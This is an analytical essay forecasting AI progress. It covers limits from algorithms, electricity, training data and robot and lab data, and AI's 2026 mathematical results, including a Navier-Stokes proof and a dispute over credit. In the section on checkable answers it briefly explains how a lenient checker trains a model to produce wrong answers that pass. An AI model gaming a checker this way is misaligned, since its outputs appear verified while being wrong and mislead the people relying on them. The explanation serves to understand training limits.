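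The post also raises the concern that the newer way of using compute, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, may only bring out abilities that a model already has. It cites an experiment in which models trained this way beat the original models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. If that held at larger scale, more training of this kind would soon stop improving the models. The theorems of 2026 make this hard to believe for mathematics, because the original models would already have had to be capable of finding proofs that had eluded everyone for decades. The question remains open for work that a computer can't check.

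Algorithmic progress is the most worrying factor because it greatly shortens the waiting times above and may depend on the other factors. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and Davidson has acknowledged that some of the best algorithms may work only at large scale. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses, with low confidence, that if compute and staff stopped growing, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in two or three years. Without growth in compute, algorithms improving threefold a year would take about four years to increase effective compute a hundredfold, and more than eight years at half that pace.

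Nobody can yet tell how much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, because the two have improved together for as long as anyone has measured them. The clearest test would be a leading company whose compute stayed nearly flat for two or three years. If the compute it needed to match its earlier results still fell by about two-thirds each year, without borrowing methods from rivals with more compute, algorithmic progress would not depend much on scale. If its gains faded, a slowdown in chips or funding would slow AI progress much more than the lost compute alone would.

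## How much electricity would the later stages need?

Training takes a great deal of power at one site, or a few linked ones, for several months, once per model. Running the model takes power for every copy for as long as that copy works, so electricity could limit how widely people can use an AI that has already reached a given stage in the laboratory.

### Power for a training run

The power a training run needs is

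P = F / (e × u × t),

where P is power in watts, F is the total FLOP in the run, e is the number of FLOP the hardware can do per joule of electricity at full speed, u is utilisation (the share of full speed the run achieves) and t is the length of the run in seconds.

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, is a good check on the formula because outsiders know roughly what it took. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, puts the run at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP over perhaps 120 days. xAI used at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at a site with a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts (MW). An H100 does 10^15 operations a second, and Epoch AI estimates its peak demand at 1,700 watts once servers and cooling are included, so e is about 5.9 × 10^11. Training runs typically achieve 30–40% utilisation. At 35% the formula gives 187 MW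 and at 40% it gives 164 MW, which is a little high but close.

The table shows the same calculation for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Input | Grok 3 | 2 × 10^29 FLOP, same hardware | 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 2030 hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per joule | 5.9 × 10^11 | 5.9 × 10^11 | 4.7 × 10^12 |
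| Utilisation | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Length of run | 120 days | 120 days | 200 days |
| **Power** | **0.19 GW** | **94 GW** | **7 GW** |

The last column assumes that chips become four times as efficient by 2030, and that switching from 16-bit to less precise 8-bit numbers doubles efficiency again. Both assumptions come from Epoch AI, whose own calculation in 2024 came to 6 GW. The 200-day run length is EPRI's figure if runs lengthen by 15% a year. A 100-day run would use the same total energy but need 14 GW. Companies can't stretch runs indefinitely to reduce the power they need, because after 14 or 15 months a rival who started later, with better chips and algorithms, would overtake them.

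EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. They assume that each year training compute grows 4.2-fold, hardware efficiency improves by 33–52% and runs lengthen by 10–20%. Dividing compute growth by the growth in efficiency and run length, and allowing for uncertainty, gives a 2.2- to 2.9-fold annual increase in power from about 100 MW in early 2025. A leading run in late 2026 would then draw roughly 400 to 650 MW. The 7 GW calculated above is in the lower half of the 2030 range, partly because compute growing 4.2-fold a year from Grok 3 would reach about 5 × 10^29 FLOP by early 2030.

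The forecast doesn't account for limits on power supply, and EPRI considers the upper end less likely to be achievable. The forecast's inputs also affect one another. If companies stop lengthening their training runs, they might build bigger sites to compensate, as the forecast assumes, or they might accept slower growth in compute.

A run of this size could still be far too small to reach the later stages. The next table shows the power needed to reach GATE's threshold for automating every task, assuming the same 2030 hardware and 200-day run. It also assumes that algorithms are 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, which is GATE's default maximum.

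| Threshold (effective FLOP) | Better algorithms only | With maximum extra inference |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 (lowest) | 3.5 GW | 0.01 GW |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 11,000 GW | 35 GW |
| 10^41 (highest) | 350 million GW | 1.1 million GW |

The world generates about 3,600 GW of electricity on average. At the default threshold, the run would need either three times that supply or about as much power as all AI data centres had at the end of 2025, depending on how far extra inference can make up for using a smaller model. At the highest threshold, with better algorithms alone, it would need twice the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nobody can estimate the last stage's electricity needs without knowing its threshold, and errors in the other inputs are trivial by comparison. The right-hand column also understates the electricity needed, because extra inference shifts much of the electricity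 use from training the model to running it.

### How many AI workers can a gigawatt support?

No standard figure exists for the electricity an AI uses in an hour of work, but published estimates exist for single requests. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for a median text query to Google's Gemini. It also cites International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates of 1.1 Wh for a standard request to an AI agent and about 50 Wh for one that involves reasoning. The IEA figures cover only the chips, which account for about 40% of the power an AI data centre uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Dividing by that share gives about 2.8 Wh and 125 Wh for the whole site.

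An AI worker making 20 such requests an hour would draw 55 watts on standard requests and 2,500 watts with reasoning. A gigawatt would therefore support 18 million workers on standard requests or 400,000 with reasoning. The rate of 20 an hour is an assumption, and halving it would double both worker counts.

Another way to estimate electricity use is from the size of the model. To produce one token, a language model does roughly two operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number it uses for that token). The table is based on H100 chips and a worker that produces 50 tokens a second around the clock. Utilisation is set at 10% because chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

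| Active parameters | Joules per token | Watts per worker | Workers per gigawatt | Multiple of a brain's 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.34 | 17 | 59 million | 0.9 |
| 100 billion | 3.4 | 170 | 5.9 million | 8.5 |
| 1 trillion | 34 | 1,700 | 590,000 | 85 |
| 10 trillion | 340 | 17,000 | 59,000 | 850 |

These assumptions seem reasonable, since they put a 500-token reply from the 100-billion-parameter model at about 0.5 Wh, not far from Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT query. But they leave out the energy a model uses to read its input. Epoch AI estimates that a query with 75,000 words of input could take 40 Wh, so an agent that keeps rereading long files could use far more than the table implies.

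The largest model in the table does 10^15 operations a second, which is Cotra's estimate for a human brain. If AI needed that much computation to match a person, it would use 850 times as much power as the brain. On Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' much higher estimate, one AI worker would need at least 1.7 GW, but that estimate now looks like a poor guide for desk work.

The brain is also a harsh standard for energy use, because the AI worker writes much faster than anyone can type and a person uses energy for more than their brain. Average electricity use in the European Union, including industry, is about 17,000 Wh per person per day, or a continuous 700 watts, and Americans use about twice that. An AI worker running on a trillion-parameter model would draw only slightly more than the average American.

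If chips keep getting 40% more efficient each year, a gigawatt will support twice as many AI workers of a given size every two years. Software has improved as well, so energy per task has recently fallen much faster, by at least a factor of ten a year according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. However, people keep finding uses for AI that need more energy. The IEA notes that reasoning, agents and video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text.

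This lets us estimate the gap between reaching a stage and using it widely. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that running a model over its lifetime will take about as much compute as training it. After a 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run, that much compute would provide 63 million worker-years from a trillion-parameter model, or 6.3 million from one with ten trillion. Even though an AI running nonstop works about four times a full-time employee's hours, this is far less than the world's more than three billion workers do in a year. If the AI could replace many of them, its developer would want to run far more copies and would need the power to do so.

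### Where supply stands

Colossus 2, the xAI site in Memphis, became the largest AI data centre in June 2026, with an estimated 946 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) now ranks it second to New Carlisle, an Amazon site used by Anthropic, at 1,037 MW. These figures cover only computing hardware. Epoch AI normally multiplies them by 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and by 1.4 for others to allow for cooling and other losses. That would make Colossus 2 the larger site, at 1.3 GW against 1.2 GW, but the difference is well within the margin of error, since about one estimate in five is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

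Epoch AI reported in September that the record for electrical power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record it tracks for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Together, these rates imply that the hardware does 43% more computing per watt each year, close to the 40% measured directly for leading chips. For a broader set of chips, the figure is 26%.

A site that could supply the 7 GW training run would have about 5.8 GW of computing hardware. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every ten months, one that large will exist in late 2028. Current projects suggest slower growth. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in May 2028, which means a doubling every 17 months. At that rate, a 7 GW site would not exist until spring 2030. Epoch AI counts a project only after construction has started, so its data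 may omit some sites that will open by then.

The IEA projects that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Our World in Data reports the IEA's figures for AI-focused sites as 155 TWh in 2025 and 465 TWh in 2030. The 7 GW run would use 34 TWh, about 7% of the 2030 figure for AI-focused sites.

AI companies currently divide their power roughly equally between training, experiments and running models, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, about 18 GW would be available to run models in 2030. With chips improving 40% a year, this would support 56 million AI workers running on a model with a trillion active parameters, or 5.6 million on one with ten trillion. These figures are close to the worker-year estimates above, though they are based on projected electricity use rather than the size of one training run.

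Some analysts think the IEA's projection is too low. Epoch AI thinks the world could have more than 100 GW of AI capacity by 2030, about twice the average draw that the IEA projects, although sites seldom run at full capacity. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% today. That range is 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios.

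### Will a shortage of power stop progress?

*The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that electricity will be harder to obtain than money or chips. In its most aggressive scenario, AI adds 83.7 GW of demand to the American grid by 2030, equivalent to the demand of Texas. Epoch AI also concluded in 2024 that power would probably be the first constraint on training runs.

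The main difficulty is that data centres are built faster than the systems that supply them with power. Developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection can generate their own power from natural gas, but orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, so turbines are in short supply too. The IEA calculates that a data centre with its own gas plant must install 30–70% more capacity than it uses, because it needs spare generators. Only about a fifth of the planned on-site gas projects in the United States have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to provide 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030.

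Very large sites raise further problems. America's largest power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, and the country's most recent plants above 3 GW took around five years to build. The load from AI servers can swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second, so operators need batteries to smooth it. Neighbours may also object to air pollution. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near xAI's first Memphis data centre after the company installed gas turbines.

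The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026. They can no longer fund all of this themselves, so a loss of confidence in financial markets could slow construction even where power is available. In August, however, Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

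The usual argument is that electricity costs little compared with chips. Ostrovsky (2026) argues in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that companies willing to pay for the hardware will probably be able to pay for the power. An H100 costs about $30,000 and, at 1,700 watts and an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, uses about $1,500 of electricity a year. Over a four-year life, the electricity costs about a fifth as much as the chip. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly cost of owning and running the chip by only 17%.

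Power accounts for a larger share of the cost if a company has to build the supply itself. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. That would be expensive but probably not prohibitive for a company that had already decided to buy the chips.

A company that can afford a turbine may still have to wait for it. Ostrovsky mentions two ways to reduce the wait. If data centres partly shut down when demand peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the existing American grid could support another 76 GW. That is nearly as much as CSIS's most aggressive scenario requires, but training runs need steady power and operators have yet to solve the technical problems. Companies could also link several sites by fibre-optic cable. Google has trained models across more than one metropolitan area, and Epoch AI has outlined a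 10 GW run across a dozen sites over thousands of kilometres.

AI progress would continue even if electricity use stopped growing. If a company used no more electricity than it does today but replaced its chips as better ones appeared, its compute would still grow by 40% a year. If algorithms also kept improving at their usual pace, progress would slow only about as much as it would if investment stopped growing. A power shortage would probably limit how many copies of a model can work at once more than it would slow progress, since every extra copy needs its own power.

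### The heat limit

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and the Earth can shed only a limited amount without warming dangerously. *GATE* therefore caps the world's usable compute at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. This is 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth each year, multiplied by 4 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, an estimate of the best efficiency that present-day chip technology could achieve. The cap applies gradually, so hardware with a nominal capacity equal to the limit would provide only half that much compute.

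The limit is a billion times the compute of the 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run, and 20 billion times GATE's figure for the world's yearly inference compute at the start of 2025. Even reaching GATE's default threshold for automating every task, without better algorithms, would take less than 2% of a year's computing at the limit.

Growth of 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for sales of AI chips, would cover that factor of 20 billion in 26 years, but electricity supply would become a constraint much sooner. If H100s running at full speed used all the world's current electricity, they could do about 7 × 10^31 FLOP a year. The heat limit allows three million times as much, but reaching it would take chips nearly 7,000 times as efficient as an H100 site and about 440 times as much electricity as the world now generates.

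## Is there enough data, and how efficiently must AI learn from it?

The same chips and electricity can be used for any kind of training, but each kind of work needs its own data. A programming model can learn from public code and from tests of whether a program runs. A robot needs recordings of movement and contact, because even ten times as much web text wouldn't teach it how hard to grip a wine glass. A system that designs drugs needs results from laboratories and patients. A stage therefore has no single data threshold, and a shortage could hold back one kind of work while another advances.

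### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much public text people have written. The 2024 revision estimates that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text on each and about four bytes per token. These figures give about 440 trillion tokens. The full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in each figure, gives 510 trillion.

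They then adjusted the stock for quality and repeated use. Only 10–40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on without making the model much worse. But a developer can train on the same text several times, and they treated this as multiplying the stock by three to five. This gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens in 2028, their median date for a training run that uses all of it. The dates range from 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI's summary of this research, *Will we run out of data?*, gives about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. In 2025 Epoch AI still gave that range and thought the largest runs could exhaust the stock before 2030.

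The training sets whose sizes have been published are well below these totals. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout in 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion for a leading Chinese model, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports 22 trillion for a family of fully open models. If the largest sets had kept growing 2.7-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, the largest would have had about 108 trillion tokens by 2026. Growth seems to have paused among developers that publish the size of their training sets, but several of the leading companies don't publish it.

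The amount of text a training run needs follows from its compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and a common rule for making the best use of compute is 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give

D = √(20C/6),

where D is the number of tokens and C is training compute in FLOP. Many current models are sparse, which means they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. According to research cited in *Slowdown After 2028*, a model that uses one parameter in 32 needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter. The last column of the table allows for this.

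| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens for a standard model | Tokens for a very sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 410 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 2 × 10^29 | 820 trillion | 2,000 trillion |

The bottom row shows the training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Even a standard model trained at that scale would need two to three times as much data as the central estimates of the stock, and a sparse model would need twice the top of the range.

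Villalobos and colleagues calculate that paying ten million people to type eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social networks could raise the total stock of text to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy and postpone the shortage by only a year and a half.

### How much more efficient must learning become?

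Under the square-root formula, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. If the supply of text stopped growing, training would have to get ten times as much out of each token. The compute in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it would rise a hundredfold in 3.3 years, so data efficiency would have to double every year. The requirement depends on the scaling law. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fits a law to small models, and that law implies a sixfold improvement instead of a tenfold one.

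Human learning shows that much larger gains in data efficiency are possible. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day encounters about 200 million words by the age of 18. Assuming 0.8 words per token, DeepSeek-V4's training set contains about 26 trillion words, or 130,000 times as many.

Critics object that the comparison leaves out most of what a child learns from. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that children absorb a vast amount of sensory data before they learn to speak. Evolution may also have given the brain better ways of learning, as Erdil argues. And a model learns law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, of which any adult knows only a small part. But people born blind learn to speak and reason, so sight can't explain the whole gap. These differences make the ratio of 130,000 a poor measure of how far AI has to go,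 but current methods are probably still far from the best possible.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models could learn with better training methods from 200 million tokens, roughly the number of words a child hears growing up. With standard training, the models soon began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting anything new. The researchers used a penalty on memorising that was up to 30 times stronger than usual, trained larger models, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, these changes would improve results as much as having 5.17 times as much data. A single small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. In a separate test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did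 with 73 billion.

These are large gains for fairly simple changes, but nobody has demonstrated them on trillions of tokens. Improvements tested at larger scale are smaller. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a design change that saved about 30% of training tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Making training ten times as data-efficient would take six or seven independent improvements of that size. According to the same paper, many claimed savings of 30% or more shrink once researchers tune the method they are comparing against, in one case to 9% at most.

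### Reading the same text again

The simplest substitute for new text is to train on the old text again. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of doing so by training small models for up to 16 passes and comparing them with models trained on fresh text. They define the value of a repeated token as

η = (U* − U) / (D − U),

where U is the number of different tokens, D is the total including repeats, and U* is the amount of fresh text that would have produced an equally good model. If η is 1, repeats are as good as new text, and if it is 0, they are worthless.

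A second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. The average value of the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300. When repeats are worth half as much as fresh text, five passes are equivalent to three times the original text (1 + 4 × 0.5), and ten passes to 5.5 times. This gain can't be added to the 300 or 400 trillion tokens above, because Villalobos and colleagues had already counted the benefit of repetition.

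Chai and Xiong found that extra compute eventually made models worse when the amount of text was fixed. Their fitted formula predicted this beyond five or six passes through the text, whether the compute went into more parameters or more passes. However, they used one training method throughout. Kim and colleagues used a stronger penalty against memorising, and their models kept improving as they grew, up to 140 times the usual size for the amount of text. At least part of the limit Chai and Xiong found therefore comes from the training method.

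A shortage of text may hurt large models more than small ones. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the penalty for having less text grew with model size, whereas the usual scaling law assumes it stays constant. They also found that hiding random words during part of the training helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, and helped larger models most. All these experiments used models with at most about 2 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading systems, which are much larger.

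### Text written by models

Synthetic data is training data that a computer generates, often with another AI model. AI models can produce enough of it. OpenAI's models were writing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. At that rate, they would produce more text in a year than DeepSeek-V4's whole training set contains. The difficulty is producing text that contains something new to the next model. Villalobos and colleagues report that models trained repeatedly on their own output can become more uniform and less realistic, though mixing in human text reduces the problem.

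Rewriting human text is a safer approach, because a fact that appears once in an obscure report can be repeated as a question and answer or in a table. Earlier studies found that this could make training several times faster. Qin and colleagues found that the benefit levels off, and sooner for larger models. Their formula implies that paraphrasing stops helping at about 7 billion parameters. However, the largest model they trained had 600 million, and they used a small model to write the paraphrases. A much stronger model would easily write better ones.

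Synthetic data doesn't have to resemble human writing to be useful. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model first trained briefly on artificial data did slightly better after 63 billion tokens of real text than an ordinary model did after 84 billion. The extra training took about 1% more compute. The average gain halved at 7 billion parameters, perhaps because those models were trained on less text relative to their size.

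Such methods could plausibly supply much of a tenfold improvement in data efficiency, but their gains overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total. Rewriting also can't add facts that people never recorded.

### Answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for human text. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers. The model generated trillions of tokens of attempts from these, around 100,000 times as many. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a similar approach for AI agents, in which developers generated practice data on a large scale and trained the model in real and artificial environments.

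The method depends on the checker. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also lets through some wrong ones. If s is the share of attempts that are correct and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

s / (s + (1 − s)f).

| Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct, if the model is right half the time | If the model is right 1% of the time |
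|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 9% |

A proof checker or a thorough set of software tests comes close to the first row. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts can then learn from that one success and improve beyond what it could do before. A checker with an error rate of 10% is still useful for work the model already does fairly well. But when the model succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, more than nine in ten of the rewarded attempts are wrong, and training teaches the model to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts.

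Work that needs judgement is usually hard to check. If a head teacher drops a subject from the timetable, the results may take years to appear, and nobody will see how the same pupils would have done if the subject had stayed. Developers can ask another model to grade the decision, but that model lacks the same evidence. They can also split off the parts that a computer can check, such as whether the timetable has clashes, but people are often paid for the parts that it can't.

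Even with a good checker, some of a model's skill may come from the text it was first trained on. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an experiment in which training on 1,000 worked solutions brought models close to the level of models trained with full reinforcement learning. So few examples are unlikely to have taught them much mathematics, which suggests that the models already had most of the skill. AI has since gone well beyond that level in mathematics, but in fields without a reliable checker, what models learn from text may still limit their skill.

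### The shortage of robot data

People wrote billions of web pages for their own reasons, and AI developers could collect them almost free. People had no similar reason to record their joint angles and fingertip pressure while washing the dishes. Videos show the work but not the forces involved.

In 2025 the roboticist Ken Goldberg called the difference a "100,000-year data gap", because a person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model. A person reading 240 words a minute without a break would read 12.6 trillion words in 100,000 years, or about 16 trillion tokens. Kimi K2's developers trained it on almost exactly that amount, and DeepSeek-V4's developers used twice as much.

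Robot datasets have grown quickly from a tiny base. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of real-world handling of objects, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. It also reported that errors fell predictably as the data grew, following a scaling law. The 270,000 hours amount to 31 years, so Goldberg's gap was still more than 3,000-fold. Closing it at 10,000 hours a week would take about 1,700 years.

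A fleet of 100,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 100,000 years of activity in about 14 months. If each hour cost $20, the total would be $17.5 billion, about 4% of what the largest technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025. To cover the cost, Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to build robots that are good enough to sell and having them collect data while they work.

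However, an hour of robot data is not equivalent to any fixed amount of reading. A robot that picks parcels from the same bins for 10,000 hours will learn little about kitchens, just as a model learns little from the ten-thousandth description of a church. Varied data is expensive to collect because it requires many different homes, objects and mistakes. The success of general language models on Playground's robot index suggests that text may replace some of the missing data. The remaining shortage is probably greatest for data on touch and force.

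### Why experiments supply data slowly

A scientific model may need data that only new experiments can produce. AlphaFold depended on a database of protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Epoch AI expects AI to need similar databases for a wider range of molecules. It argues that such data matters most when other data can't replace it and when collecting it takes special skills or equipment.

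A large volume of data doesn't remove the need for experiments. Villalobos and colleagues cite a forecast that laboratories would produce 2 million to 40 million terabytes of genetic data a year by 2025. But this data alone doesn't show how a patient will respond to a new drug. To find out, researchers have to give the drug to some patients, wait, and compare them with patients who didn't take it. Because this takes time, Epoch AI expects that any drug approved through clinical trials by 2030 was already in development in 2025.

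Automated laboratories can do more experiments at once and work through the night, but they can't make cells divide faster. Suppose one round of an experiment takes three weeks, two for the cells to grow and one for people to prepare samples and analyse results. If robots and AI did the people's work instantly, the laboratory would complete 26 rounds a year instead of 17. If it also tested 1,000 samples in each round instead of ten, it would collect about 150 times as much data.

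Whether that leads to a discovery 150 times sooner depends on how the research is organised. If one of 1,024 known genes causes a disease, a laboratory that tests half the remaining candidates together in each round will find it in ten rounds, while one that tests every gene separately at the same time needs only one. Extra capacity can therefore save time when scientists can list the possibilities in advance. It helps much less when each result suggests a question that nobody would have thought to ask before, and hardly at all when the experiment is a five-year trial.

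Simulation can replace experiments where the underlying laws are known and a computer can solve them, as with the flow of air over a wing. It can also pick out the most promising of a million molecules, so a laboratory has to make only a few. But it can't reveal a side effect whose mechanism is missing from the model. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may get past a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by learning from its own activity in simulation and the real world. That seems likely for software and plausible for robots. In medicine, learning from real-world activity will still take as long as the body takes to respond.

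### Telling a limit from a higher cost

Qin and colleagues distinguish training runs limited by compute, by data and by the size of the model. Their distinction suggests a way to test whether a shortage of data is blocking progress to any stage. Developers would keep the data for one kind of work fixed, raise compute a hundredfold and use the extra compute for the best methods available: larger models, stronger penalties against memorising, rewritten text and simulated practice. If performance kept improving, the shortage of data would only be increasing the compute needed to reach the stage. If performance stopped improving, they would add fresh data without adding compute. If it then improved again, data had been the limit. If it didn't, that would suggest the problem was the model, the training method or the test itself.

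The test would have to use the best available methods, because a weak one can make data look like the limit too early, as the contrast between Chai and Xiong's results and those of Kim and colleagues shows. It would also have to use models about as large as the leading ones, since most of the evidence so far comes from models hundreds of times smaller.

Even a shortage that passes this test may only raise the cost, if companies can pay people to write, operate robots or record their decisions. Data limits how soon a stage can arrive when no amount of money could produce the data sooner. For household robots, the evidence would be that a company had collected varied recordings from many thousands of homes and its robots still improved steadily with each new batch, but not with extra compute or simulation. The stage would then arrive only as fast as fleets of robots could gather experience.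 For drug discovery, the evidence would be that a model chose better compounds after each set of trial results but made no progress between them.

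## How close is AI to autonomous scientific discovery?

AI has not yet reached fully autonomous scientific discovery, which would mean choosing an important question, investigating it and establishing the answer without human direction. It has come closest in mathematics, where it settled several of the most famous open problems during 2026, although people had posed all of them. In experimental science, AI suggests useful hypotheses and can sometimes run the experiments, but testing still takes as long as cells and patients need to respond. We can grade how autonomous a result was by asking who chose the problem, who supplied the method and who checked the answer.

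### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units,

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p is pressure, ν is viscosity and f is any outside force. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Its rules accept either a proof that flows without an outside force always stay smooth, or an example of a breakdown, in which a smooth outside force may act on the fluid.

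OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes such a breakdown. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite. Several terms in the equation become infinitely large but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth.

OpenAI's staff started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. They set many agents, all running a new internal model, to work on all the open ones. The agents could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Staff told some groups to look for a proof of smoothness and others to look for a breakdown. They also set easier problems, including one on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. About 100 agents solved that problem in roughly 50 hours.

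Staff then decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Clay problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

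The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, out of 300 billion on all the problems. The software developer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, or about $6.5 million for the Navier–Stokes share. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

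Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents found the vortex and proved that it works, but people chose the problem, divided it into cases, picked the warm-up exercise and decided where to focus, which is much of what the head of a research group does.

### The dispute over credit

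Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying closely related problems in a personal collaboration. They used language models from both companies to extend the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with originating the approach that uses an outside force. After a slow year, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved in August that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force.

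Buckmaster says OpenAI started on the forced version, which hardly anyone else was pursuing, after hearing about this unpublished work. Buckmaster had also been putting drafts into Codex, and asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges that the pair were first on the forced Euler problem. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out.

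The dispute affects how much of the method we can attribute to the agents. The official problem statement mentions an outside force, so OpenAI's staff could have suggested that approach without any inside knowledge. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. Whoever is right, people supplied the question and the answer built on earlier human work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force, again with a great deal of help from AI.

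### Hundreds of problems in one day

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%, and 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

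Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole exercise cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 problems in the release.

*Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes how little a person now has to do: find an open problem written down by a respected mathematician, paste it into a model with a few words of encouragement, and wait an hour or two. The user doesn't need to suggest a method, but the mathematician has already judged that the problem is worth solving.

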